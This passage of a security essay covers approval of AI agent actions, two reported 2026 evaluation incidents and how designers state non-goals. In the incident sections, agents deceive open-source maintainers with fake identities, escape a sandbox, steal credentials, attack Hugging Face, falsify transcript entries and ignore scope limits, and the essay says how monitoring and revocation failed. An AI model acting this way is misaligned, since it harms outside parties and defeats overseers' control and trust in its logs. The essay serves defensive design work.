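Kodathala and colleagues also tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 attacks and 11 harmless requests. Across 6,120 decisions, the models refused 30% of attacks when they had only the agent's description and 98% when they had the trusted card, and every model improved.

The models also refused 16% of harmless requests on the trusted card, compared with none on the agent's description. Most of these refusals were an artifact of the test. Kodathala and colleagues had filled message bodies with placeholders to avoid using real content, and the models cited a placeholder as the reason for 88 of the 103 refusals. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

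This is good evidence that automated approvers should be shown the actual call, but not that they could replace the finance manager. The models had the user's exact request to compare with each action, whereas an approver can't tell from an instruction such as "pay this month's invoices" which invoices are genuine. And if a model approves a payment, the record no longer shows that a person agreed to it.

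### How carefully people approve

Kodathala and colleagues used simulated approvers with assumed error rates instead of people, and they say their results don't show how often people catch attacks. The 3% figure comes from a program that already knows what the correct card looks like, and they treat its performance as an upper bound on human performance. Their tests also can't show whether a phone makes people more attentive or how quickly people tire of requests.

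Other studies have tested the people who approve requests, and the results are discouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Anthropic's coding agent, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

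Anthropic was arguing for that automated check. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful, and they didn't know what the study was measuring. In a browser game about approving agent commands, by contrast, players missed about one threat in three over some 40,000 plays, according to scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. The players presumably knew to look for threats, which probably explains much of the difference. A finance manager asked for approval halfway through other work is more like the testers.

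Anthropic also reports that its users approve 97% of permission requests. That figure is weaker evidence, because most requests are safe and a careful user would approve nearly all of them too.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, of whom 64% said they often approve at least one type of agent action without close review. Among careful code reviewers, the figure was 61%. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful, since the figure was 70% among those who knew of security or privacy problems with agents and 43% among the rest. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The sample wasn't representative, and people may not report their own habits accurately.

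Like Anthropic's study, *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) suggests that scrutiny declines with experience. It followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, while their detailed comments fell by 22%.

### Does a truthful card help people?

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) report the closest human test of trusted rendering in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. They divided 80 volunteers among four displays and asked each volunteer to judge six harmful and six harmless requests.

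| What the person saw | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The arguments, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a summary of the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

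More information seems to help people, but far less than it helped the language models. Only 20 people used each display, and the difference between the last two could be due to chance. Half of the requests were harmful, which probably made people more suspicious than they would be at work.

An accurate description may also fail to keep an agent to its task. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its assigned tasks. All the descriptions were plain and truthful, but people who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones. They probably did want some of these actions, since 30 of 34 people let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the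 34 also let it read their private messages.

Another group in Yan's study wrote their own rules first and mostly chose "ask me". They received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions that reached them. The comparison is limited because people saw only the kinds of action they had chosen to be asked about. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that fewer requests alone lead to more careful decisions.

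These results matter most when an agent keeps asking. ASU locks a requester out after three denials. If the approver accepts each harmful card with probability *m*, and the decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of three gets through is

1 − (1 − *m*)³

If *m* is 20%, this is about 49%, close to the 45% to 60% that Kodathala and colleagues measured for flooding with the limits on. If *m* is 43.3%, the rate for exact arguments in Hossain and colleagues' study, it is about 82%. This is only a rough guide, because people saw different displays in that study and a first denial might make people more suspicious. A company shouldn't rely on the finance manager alone to stop a hostile agent. It should keep the $5,000 and $20,000 limits even for payments she has approved.

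### The person who approves

Kodathala and colleagues exclude a person who knowingly approves a harmful action that the card displays truthfully. This exclusion is reasonable but, like Ganesan's, does not cover a manager who approves without reading the card, or who reads it and believes the forged invoice.

ASU's guarantee doesn't cover these cases either. It ensures that no action requiring approval runs unless she approved the action or a standing permission that covers it, and a careless tap counts as approval. In their formal proofs, Kodathala and colleagues assume that the person decides from the card's trusted fields. When they removed this assumption, the proof software found an attack in which the agent described a payment of 5 to Alice and the person approved a payment of 500 to the attacker. The assumption is doubtful if the agent's explanation is visible. *Are You Sure?* (Li,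 Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 303 people in which only 8.6% noticed when a compromised agent was deceiving them.

A better exclusion would be that the gateway treats a careless or mistaken approval as valid. ASU's warning about first-time recipients might help with the forged invoice, but only if the manager reads the warning and checks the account.

### Reads, other routes and the phone

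The second exclusion is information that leaks through reads the policy allows. The 3% of AgentDojo attacks that still succeeded against ASU all used actions that needed no approval, such as fetching a web page. An agent could leak confidential data by putting it in the address of a page it fetches. Asking a person to approve every read would catch some of these leaks but add many routine requests.

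A user can also approve a leak when the confirmation card is accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' example, a user lets an agent send an auditor only summary totals. Injected text makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file and ask to send it to the auditor. The card shows the correct tool, file name and recipient, and all three are permitted. ASU's record describes one call and doesn't include where a file's contents came from. Scripts cause a similar problem, because approving "python3 setup.py" permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents harming files and attributes 31 of them partly to requests that showed a command but not its effect on files.

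Kodathala and colleagues also exclude sandbox escapes that bypass the gateway to reach a service. As with aiAuthZ, an agent with access to a payment credential may be able to bypass the gateway without escaping the sandbox.

The last exclusion is a compromised phone. A passkey signs the value it receives without displaying it, so malware could show the manager one payment while she signs for another, as in the hijacked-screen attack on AP2. The attacker would also need a harmful request waiting at the gateway, which a compromised agent could supply. An approval page that shows the wrong payment could cause the same mismatch without malware on the phone, so the proofs also assume that the page shows the payment she is signing for.

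## Agents as the source of harm: two evaluation incidents of 2026

Kodathala and colleagues had to script the hostile agent in their tests of approval. In July 2026, agents in two other sets of tests attacked outside organizations without being scripted to, and no outsider had broken into the agents' runtimes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, ran one set, and OpenAI ran the other.

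### AISI's open internet connection

AISI was measuring how well agents could break into simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts between them. In 10 of these runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. AISI traces the 19 actions, which weren't separate incidents, mainly to one agent's sustained effort.

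That agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project, which it had apparently mistaken for part of the challenge. It created fake identities to vouch for the code and wrote to the maintainers under false names. A maintainer refused the code. A suspicious member of the public ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical paper that Willison (2026) reproduced. AISI found no real-world harm, but it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

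AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous hacking. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in. One agent used the Tor anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's restrictions, but the agents didn't have to bypass any of AISI's controls.

AISI had told the agents to solve the challenge. It hadn't told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads, because such instructions hadn't seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the challenge look impossible within its scope, though agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, Schneier (2026) concluded from the prompt that the agents had found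 loopholes in the rules rather than broken them. That seems right about the prompt, but the gap in the instructions didn't give the agents permission to attack, and AISI couldn't have given it anyway because the project belonged to someone else.

### From OpenAI's sandbox to Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access. They could fetch software packages from an internal server, and many of them used the same credential to do so. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

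- In May, agents in training runs began leaving messages for one another on the package server. They needed only their ordinary permissions for this.
- On June 26, agents used a flaw in the server to become its administrators. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, but on-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, after heavy use had crashed the server, OpenAI investigated, took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7 with a rebuilt server.
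- On July 8 and 9, agents set up new message boards and found other ways to reach the internet. Some also gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox.
- On July 10, an agent found 14 credentials belonging to users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Someone had exposed them in a public dataset.
- From July 11 to 13, agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on 41 production workers, take more credentials and copy four private code repositories.
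- On July 19, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to the earlier attack.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it or OpenAI knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face had recorded more than 17,000 events and recognized the work of autonomous agents, but it couldn't tell which model they used. It found no tampering with public models or datasets.

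OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spend six days examining the agents' messages and reasoning. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an unreleased research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation stopped at July 13. The researchers had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, and warn that it made errors.

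### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way. In OpenAI's tests, 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

OpenAI describes the agents as cheating by looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents already knew how to compute the correct answers, but believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. OpenAI hadn't implemented that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers. The two explanations overlap. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, the AI analysis found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer or gain access to it, and 89 hoped for solutions or records of earlier attempts.

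These agents had clearer instructions than AISI's. OpenAI had told them to use only the specified vulnerability, and many acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least one agent refused to take part. A few considered alerting a person, but Wijk and colleagues found none that tried to do so.

### Excess access and broken isolation

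| Assumption | AISI's tests | OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|
| The operator wants whatever the controls allow | False, because the agents could contact anyone | False, because ordinary permissions were enough to run a message board |
| The sandbox contains the agent | True | False |
| Only the rightful holder uses a credential | No reported failure | False, because agents used other people's |
| Only the issuer can create credentials | No reported failure | False, because agents obtained a signing key and made their own |
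| Records of the agent's actions are accurate | No reported failure | False for some of the transcripts |

At AISI, the agents' technical access was much wider than their intended authority. AISI wanted them to download tools, but the connection it gave them also let them open accounts, send messages and propose code to strangers. This was authorized misuse, at least in terms of AISI's network controls. The invoice agent would be in the same position if the company gave it unrestricted use of a bank account but expected it to pay only invoices. A statement that the sandbox protects AISI's other systems but not the rest of the internet would have described the risk accurately, and the sandbox did protect those systems.

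That kind of exclusion wouldn't cover what happened at OpenAI. Its controls forbade internet access, but the agents bypassed them by taking over the package server and escaping from the sandbox. They also obtained the server's signing key, an issuer key in the sense used earlier. After that, the server might correctly verify an administrator's credential that an agent had made for itself, so no guarantee that depended on the server's decisions could be relied on.

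A designer has to consider the two cases together, because misuse of permitted access can turn into an attack on the controls. OpenAI's agents were using their ordinary permissions to leave messages more than a month before any of them became an administrator, and they later used the board to share credentials and attack methods.

### What a verified identity would have added

AISI knew which model was behind each run, and better proof of the model's identity wouldn't have changed what its network allowed. As with the two $4,200 payments, a request to read a page on GitHub can look the same whether the agent is looking for a tool to use or a target to attack.

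Identity checks would have been more useful to the maintainers. In AISI's most serious run, the agent used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer of the malicious code. If GitHub had been able to link the two accounts, the maintainers could have ignored the endorsement, but they would still have had to decide whether the code was safe.

At OpenAI, the shared credential made it harder to tell the agents apart. Otsuka and colleagues found that shared keys are common. Separate credentials would have helped OpenAI trace the messages and cut off particular agents, but wouldn't have made the agents follow their instructions. An agent with the signing key could also have claimed any identity.

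On July 13, one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an action it hadn't intended. Some agents then began to sign their messages, and Wijk and colleagues counted at least 19 agents with public keys and 429 signed messages. A signature showed that a message came from the same key as earlier ones. No agent on the board had authority over Hugging Face's servers, and signing a message couldn't give it any. At least one agent also acted on a signed approval without checking the signature.

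### Runtime compromise without an outsider

A compromised runtime usually suggests malware. The hostile client code that Fett and colleagues describe and the malicious package in the invoice example both come from outsiders. An operator might therefore judge the risk by how likely an attacker is to get in, and conclude that careful control of software packages is enough.

At OpenAI, the agents wrote or adapted the hostile code while working on their assigned tasks. An exclusion for a compromised runtime should therefore apply regardless of how the compromise begins. aiAuthZ and AID-Guard treat the agent's process as hostile, which covers this case if the agent stays inside that process. But Tong and colleagues also assume that the underlying machine is uncompromised, and OpenAI's agents broke out into the virtual machine around them.

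Designers also have to allow for many runtimes failing at once. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack and found that over 90% quickly joined in. Agents running the same model had similar reasons to take part, and they may have treated requests and assignments from one another as instructions. This resembles prompt injection, except that the text came from other agents in the same organization.

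### Narrower access, limits and separate duties

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The two cases support that view but also suggest which controls would have reduced the harm.

AISI could have prevented much of the trouble by giving the agents narrower network access. A list of permitted sites would have blocked messages sent through other services. GitHub is harder to restrict because an agent may need to download tools from it, so the control would have to allow downloads but block new accounts and posts. AISI was already using fine-grained network controls in its other evaluations and is now adding them to these.

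OpenAI had narrowed its agents' access much further, but they got out through the package server. Any service that an agent can reach may be part of the trusted computing base for its isolation, even if it only supplies software. OpenAI has since removed the package server from this environment and says it is adding two independent layers of network isolation for high-risk work, both of which an agent would have to defeat to get out.

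Limiting how long agents could run would probably have helped at OpenAI, which found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join the message board. A rate limit for each agent looks weaker, because the agents posted only about 63,000 messages excluding files, or roughly 50 each over five days. They split each file into hundreds or thousands of entries, which might have been easier to notice. Rate limits also do little about a single damaging act, such as getting one malicious code change accepted.

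A spending limit that the agent can't change still caps how much money can be lost. But if 700 invoice agents acted together and each had a $20,000 daily limit, they could spend $14 million in a day. The company would also need a limit on its agents' combined spending.

Separation of duties, which requires different parties to propose and approve an action, worked well in AISI's case. The agent could propose code but needed a maintainer to accept it, and it spent much of its effort trying to manufacture that approval. The approver has to be independent, so a second agent running the same model is a doubtful choice. One of OpenAI's agents did veto another's plan to email the owner of a private dataset, calling it social engineering, and the other complied. But so many agents joined the attack that a company shouldn't rely on such vetoes.

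### Monitoring and revocation

The misbehavior began on July 25. AISI's monitoring detected the Tor traffic on July 28, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI had been relying on general network monitoring and is now introducing a system that monitors each test as it runs and can block actions.

OpenAI had an alert two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began but responded late, mainly because of how people handled it. Staff let the test continue in June, and in early July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't grasp the importance of the message board. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their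 plans openly in their reasoning, but OpenAI made it in hindsight.

Monitoring also depends on records that the agent can't alter, so a log is safer if it is written outside the runtime. METR's earlier list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026), includes 25 incidents that involved both overreach and deception, but none in which an agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence. OpenAI's agents came closer to this. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained falsified entries, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. These were small tests, and the preparations were still visible. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. The two accounts can both be right if those logs are separate from the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received.

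Revocation worked against particular credentials but was much less effective against the agents themselves. When Hugging Face cut off access on July 13, some agents noted that their tokens had stopped working. OpenAI revoked its agents' credentials on July 5 but restarted the tests on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8. On July 19, agents running a different internal model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create new administrator credentials. OpenAI had canceled the tokens but left the agents free to find others, whereas Context.ai stopped its intruder but not the stolen tokens. OpenAI stopped all use of the research model on July 25.

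Chance may have helped too. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs, but they don't know why.

### How far the tests resemble ordinary use

Both organizations had made misbehavior more likely than in a normal product by giving agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and removing filters that customers' agents would have. OpenAI had also trained its research model to persist and collaborate. AISI says it can't be sure when its agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and it has no clear indication of similar behavior outside tests.

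OpenAI later ran ExploitGym with the instructions and software used in its commercial coding agent. In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall to less than 1% of its earlier level. An automated reviewer that OpenAI offers to customers would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it checked.

The value of a hundredfold reduction depends on how many agents a company runs and whether they can communicate. If one agent in 20 would attack without the safeguards, one in 2,000 would attack with them, and a company could still expect about five attacks in 10,000 runs. One agent may be enough to involve others. A single agent started the main message board at OpenAI, and 53 had posted on it within three hours.

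Some of the conditions behind the incidents are common in ordinary work. Companies give agents shared keys, broad internet access and tasks that turn out to be impossible because a file is missing or a tool is broken. In May, before the ExploitGym attacks, one of OpenAI's agents tried to break through the package server because it couldn't open the links in a spreadsheet task. An invoice agent has less reason to attack its own runtime than an agent with a hacking task, but it could face a similar obstacle if the payment service refused an invoice the agent had been told to pay.

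## Writing the non-goals: the cases compared and a worked statement

The company should know in advance which of its controls would still work if an invoice agent tried to get around a refused payment. The table compares this across the cases.

| Case | What has to work | Failure excluded, or assumed not to happen | Guarantee lost | Who handles the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IETF agent identity draft | Credential issuer, runtime | A bad translation of the task into permissions | The permissions match the task | Each company that adopts the draft |
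| Agent Identity Protocol draft | Proxy, registry | A runtime that avoids the proxy; tools that accept other callers | The agent uses only allowlisted tools | Whoever runs the tool servers |
| aiAuthZ | Gateway host, master key, users' keys | A fully compromised gateway host | All of them | The gateway's administrators |
| AID-Guard | Approval key, gateway, database, adapter and their machine | A bad policy, or a misunderstanding of the user's wishes | The user wants the approved actions | The person who approves the list |
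| Salesloft Drift | Drift's token store and, probably, Salesloft's GitHub account | Theft of the tokens | Only Drift uses the connection | Salesloft, Salesforce and each customer |
| Agent Authenticator | Secure hardware, authenticator, identity provider | An attacker with administrator privileges on the agent's machine | Only the agent's programs get signatures | The machine's owner |
| AP2 | Trusted surface, signing keys, verifiers | A bad translation of the user's request into limits | The limits match the request | The agent's provider and the user |
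| Agent Step-Up | Gateway, phone, an attentive approver | A compromised phone | A person agreed to the action | The approver |
| AISI's tests | The models' restraint | Misuse of open internet access | Outsiders are safe from the agents | The open-source maintainers, as it turned out |
| OpenAI's tests | Sandbox, package server | Escape from the sandbox | The agents stay off the internet | Hugging Face, as it turned out |

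In most rows, the people in the last column didn't write the design. The maintainers and Hugging Face had no part in the tests.

### Four published lists of limits

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a gateway that keeps a history of each session. The policy can let an agent read confidential files or send external email, but not both in one session. The paper's non-goals include protecting against compromise of the gateway's infrastructure, checking the meaning of each call's arguments, and preventing poor choices among permitted actions.

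Muruaga also measured what these exclusions leave open. In a benchmark of 1,054 scripted attacks, the gateway blocked all 544 that combined actions to steal data. Of the 510 that did harm more directly, 60.4% succeeded because a single permitted action was enough, as it is when an agent pays a forged invoice.

Muruaga's threat model also assumes that the attacker can't operate across sessions. This exclusion is more doubtful, because starting a second session takes little skill. An attack that read data in one session and sent it in another succeeded in Muruaga's own tests. Muruaga reports this result and lists tracking across sessions as future work, so the exclusion is closer to an unfinished feature than to a non-goal.

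In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) promises a "mandatory, non-bypassable" check on every action with outside effects. The stated non-goals are mistaken intentions, insecure tools and misuse by privileged people. The most important condition is an assumption that "execution endpoints obey" the check's decisions. In Fatmi's tests, all 10,000 direct calls to a tool failed because the test tool accepted only requests with a signed permission. A payment service that accepts any caller with a token would have let them through.

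Fatmi also offers a version of the check that runs inside the agent's runtime. This version "assumes host integrity". Fatmi maintains that the choice of deployment doesn't affect what the check guarantees, but if malicious code gets into the runtime, that choice may determine whether the check works.

AGNTCY's *Architecture* describes SHADI, open-source software that runs agents in a sandbox and releases secrets only to verified programs. Its non-goals include protection against a compromised operating system and full privacy for network metadata "in v1", which suggests that metadata privacy may come later.

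AGNTCY usefully separates two risks that people often call credential theft. The wrong program might receive a secret, or the right program might receive it and then leak it because of a prompt injection. SHADI's new delivery method mainly addresses the first risk, but the list of non-goals doesn't mention the second. AGNTCY also lists theft of secrets from inside the sandbox as "Blocked", but this depends on the operator blocking network access, which an invoice agent needs to make payments.

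Microsoft has published the longest list, for its open-source Agent Governance Toolkit. Microsoft's *Architecture* says the toolkit checks every agent action against a policy before the action runs, and *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains what these checks miss. For example, a policy might let an agent read a customer database and post to Slack, and the toolkit wouldn't detect the agent posting the customer list. It also doesn't track which credentials an agent still holds from earlier tasks.

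Most entries include an example and a workaround, and many describe a planned fix. Microsoft also names the layer that should handle each remaining kind of problem, such as content filters for false statements and containers for escape attempts. A limitation of one system can be the main purpose of another. Muruaga's gateway, for example, is designed to stop the Slack leak.

Microsoft (2026) announced in April that governance was "a pip install and a few lines of configuration away". The configuration matters because Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit allows every action if nobody has loaded a policy. The *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* warns that an agent with no policy loaded can still appear as "governed".

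The threat model's list of residual risks leaves out malicious code that runs in the same process as the check. Microsoft says the enforcement boundary is the Python interpreter and recommends running each agent in its own container "with the governance middleware inside". The container helps protect other agents and the host machine, but a malicious package inside it might be able to disable the check.

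### A form for each non-goal

These lists and cases suggest eight things to write down about each non-goal.

| Field | What to write | A case that shows why |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker's capability | What the attacker can do, regardless of how they became able to do it | OpenAI's agents compromised their own environment without an outsider's help |
| Reason for the exclusion | Why this design can't or shouldn't stop the attack | Fett and colleagues explain why they exclude hostile code in the client |
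| Guarantees lost | Each promise that fails | Cao and Arango Gutierrez name the bypass but not the promise it breaks |
| Guarantees kept | Each promise that still holds, and what enforces it | Tong and colleagues do this for several of AID-Guard's keys |
| Greatest expected damage | An amount of money, or the data at risk | METR's stolen key had no spending limit |
| Responsible party | Someone who has agreed to handle the problem and can do so | The maintainers in AISI's case had agreed to nothing |
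| Detection | Which record would show the attack, and who reads it | Cloudflare rebuilt a deleted export job from other logs |
| Recovery | What to revoke, repair and replace, in order | Salesloft asked customers to reconnect before it had secured its token store |

*Delegation Without Trust* already covers part of the form. It names the attacker's capability and the lost guarantee: a stolen token works if the attacker can present the victim's workload identity, which the paper calls "a stated assumption, not a flaw". Its simulations also suggest what survives, since a compromised sub-agent could reach an average of only 1.5 of 8,100 actions. An operator would still have to work out who protects the workload identities and how anyone would notice a theft.

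### Writing down what each check establishes

*Security Principal and Verifier Binding for Agent Communication Protocols* (Bu, 2026), an individual Internet-Draft last revised in August, starts from successful checks rather than failures. It lists 14 kinds of claim that a protocol may rely on, such as which agent is acting, who authorized the task and whether a permission is still current.

Designers fill in a row for each claim. They name its carrier (the field or credential that contains it) and the party that verifies it. They also state the rule for checking it, the session or action it is tied to, how the verifier knows it is current, and what happens if the check fails. Perhaps the most useful entry is the "accepted result", which is what the rest of the system may conclude from a successful check. Bu asks designers to include in this entry important conclusions that the rest of the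 system may not draw.

Part of the matrix for the invoice agent might look like this, with the gateway as the verifier in every row.

| Claim | Carrier | How the gateway knows it is current | Accepted result | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which agent is acting | Access token | Ten-minute expiry | The caller has a valid token for the invoice agent | The caller is the agent's own software |
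| Who authorized the task | Finance manager's policy entry | Current policy version | She set these limits | She approved this invoice |
| What the agent may do | Policy and running total | Today's total | The payment is within both limits | The company wants the payment |
| What happened | Payment service's receipt | Matching payment number | The service reports that it paid | The money reached the right supplier |

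The last column is close to a list of non-goals, and designers can produce it without first imagining every attack.

Bu also doesn't let designers count a mechanism from another specification as a current guarantee unless they name the dependency and say what happens if it fails. Kasselman and colleagues' statement that the cited security considerations "apply in full" wouldn't meet this standard. Under Bu's rules, designers also can't call a check implemented until a test shows it rejecting a bad input. Such a test would probably have shown that the Agent Identity Protocol draft omits the comparison between the signed hash and the call.

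Some of the rules concern combined results. If a check depends on another whose outcome is unknown, its outcome is unknown too. Bu's rule of "no elevation by composition" says that a combined result can't imply more than the separate results support. Even if the gateway has verified the token, the policy and the receipt, those results together don't establish that the finance manager approved this $4,800 payment.

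Bu also describes an agent that presents a valid, narrow permission but could reach the same resource with a different credential, so nobody can conclude that the permission limited what the agent did. This is a general version of the bypass in Cao and Arango Gutierrez's draft.

The matrix doesn't replace the form, because it has no fields for the damage, the responsible party or recovery. It is also large, with 19 fields in each row. A protocol that used all 14 claims would need 266 entries, though Bu lets designers omit claims they don't rely on. Software can check that the entries are consistent, but a person has to judge whether one result supports another.

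### Calculating the greatest loss

For an agent that spends money, a simple formula gives the damage figure:

loss ≤ min(*B*, *r* × *m* × *T*)

*B* is the remaining budget, *r* the number of payments per minute, *m* the largest value per payment, and *T* the number of minutes until the attacker's access ends.

Suppose a thief copies a ten-minute bearer token before the agent has paid anything that day, and the gateway accepts one payment a minute. Without a daily cap, the thief could take 1 × $5,000 × 10 = $50,000. The $20,000 cap stops them after four payments. Halving the token's lifetime wouldn't reduce this loss, since five minutes is still long enough to reach the cap. A shorter lifetime reduces the loss only if it is below *B* / (*r* × *m*), which is four minutes here.

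If malicious code in the runtime can renew tokens for six hours, *T* is 360 minutes and the uncapped figure is $1.8 million. The capped figure is still $20,000, provided the six hours don't include midnight.

These figures assume that the cap works, so it has to be somewhere the attacker doesn't control.

| Attacker controls | Daily cap in the runtime | Daily cap in the gateway | Daily cap at the payment service |
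|---|---|---|---|
| A copied token for ten minutes | $50,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The runtime for six hours | $1.8 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| The gateway for six hours | The account balance | The account balance | $20,000 |

In the first row, the thief sends requests straight to the gateway, so a total kept in the runtime never includes them. In the last row, the attacker can also ignore the $5,000 limit and the limit of one payment a minute, because the gateway enforces both. Neither *r* nor *m* then restricts anything.

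*B* also has to cover every way of getting a fresh budget. Muruaga keeps budgets outside the agent's control, and sub-agents inherit what their parents have already spent. But each budget applies to one session, so an attacker who could open five sessions might get five budgets. Someone with the issuer key could also get fresh budgets by creating new agents, unless the gateway adds their payments together.

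A daily cap resets every midnight. METR's attacker used the stolen key for three weeks, and a thief who took $20,000 a day for that long would take $420,000 in total. *T* must therefore include the time before anyone notices, the time needed to revoke access, and the remaining life of any token already issued.

The formula doesn't work for stolen data. For the Drift customers, a better measure of the damage would have been a list of the records and credentials the tokens could reach.

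### A statement for the invoice agent

Suppose the company has improved its setup. The agent now pays from its own account, and the payment service enforces a $20,000 daily cap that the gateway's credential can't change. The gateway accepts one payment a minute across all agents. At 9 a.m. every working day, an accounts clerk compares the payment service's records with the company's purchase orders. The agent still uses bearer tokens. The company's statement might read as follows.

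The agent's account cannot pay out more than $20,000 in a calendar day if the payment service works correctly. No single payment exceeds $5,000 if the gateway also works correctly. The company does not guarantee that the agent's own software requested a payment, or that anyone wanted it.

1. Hostile code runs in the agent's runtime, whether an outsider or the agent put it there. The gateway cannot distinguish its requests from the agent's. The company can no longer tell whether the agent's own software requested a payment, but both limits hold. The loss should be at most $40,000 between two weekday checks, or $80,000 over a weekend. The platform team is responsible for the runtime. The clerk looks for payments without a purchase order. If there are any, the platform team revokes the agent's key, rebuilds the runtime from a clean copy, and only then issues a new key.

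2. Someone copies a token or the agent's key. The gateway accepts any current token, and the key can obtain new ones. The company plans to add proof of possession by March, which will make a copied token useless by itself but will not stop a thief with the key. The company cannot tell the thief from the agent, but both limits hold. A token alone could cost $20,000, or $40,000 if it is valid across midnight. A copied key could cost as much as hostile code in the runtime. The security team is responsible for storing the key and watches the authorization server's log for unfamiliar network addresses. After a theft, it revokes the key, waits ten minutes for the last token to expire, and finds the leak before issuing a new key.

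3. The agent requests a payment that the company does not want, because someone deceived it or because it made a mistake. The request can look exactly like one for a payment the company does want. Both limits hold, and the log still shows which agent made the request. The clerk should notice an invoice with no purchase order at the next check. A forgery that copies a real order but changes the bank details may go unnoticed until the real supplier complains, so the company can limit the loss per day but not the total. The finance manager is responsible for these payments. She asks the bank to return the money and corrects the supplier's details.

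4. Someone controls the gateway. The design needs a component that applies the policy, and this is it. The $5,000 limit fails and the gateway's log becomes unreliable, but the payment service still enforces the daily cap. The loss should be at most $40,000 between two weekday checks, or $80,000 over a weekend. The security team is responsible for the gateway. The clerk uses the payment service's records, which the gateway cannot change. After an attack, the security team cancels the gateway's credential at the payment service, rebuilds the gateway and restores the policy from a separate copy.

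5. Someone has the issuer key. The gateway has to trust this key to recognize agents. The names of agents in the log become unreliable, but both limits hold because the gateway counts all agents together. The greatest loss is the same as for a compromised gateway. The security team is responsible for the key and compares the gateway's log with its own list of agents. After a theft, it removes the key from the gateway and reissues every agent's credentials.

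6. Someone controls the payment service. The company cannot check the service's systems, and none of its guarantees hold. The company never keeps more than $100,000 in the account, and that is the most it could lose. The finance manager is responsible for the contract with the service. She compares the bank's statement with the service's records each week, and if they differ, she asks the bank to freeze the account.

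Writing out the numbers can change the design. In this example, the weekend doubles the maximum loss from a compromised runtime, so the company might have the payment service refuse all payments from Friday evening until the clerk finishes Monday's check. An attacker who started on Friday morning could then take only $20,000, and few suppliers would mind waiting until Monday.

### Whether non-goals excuse weak designs

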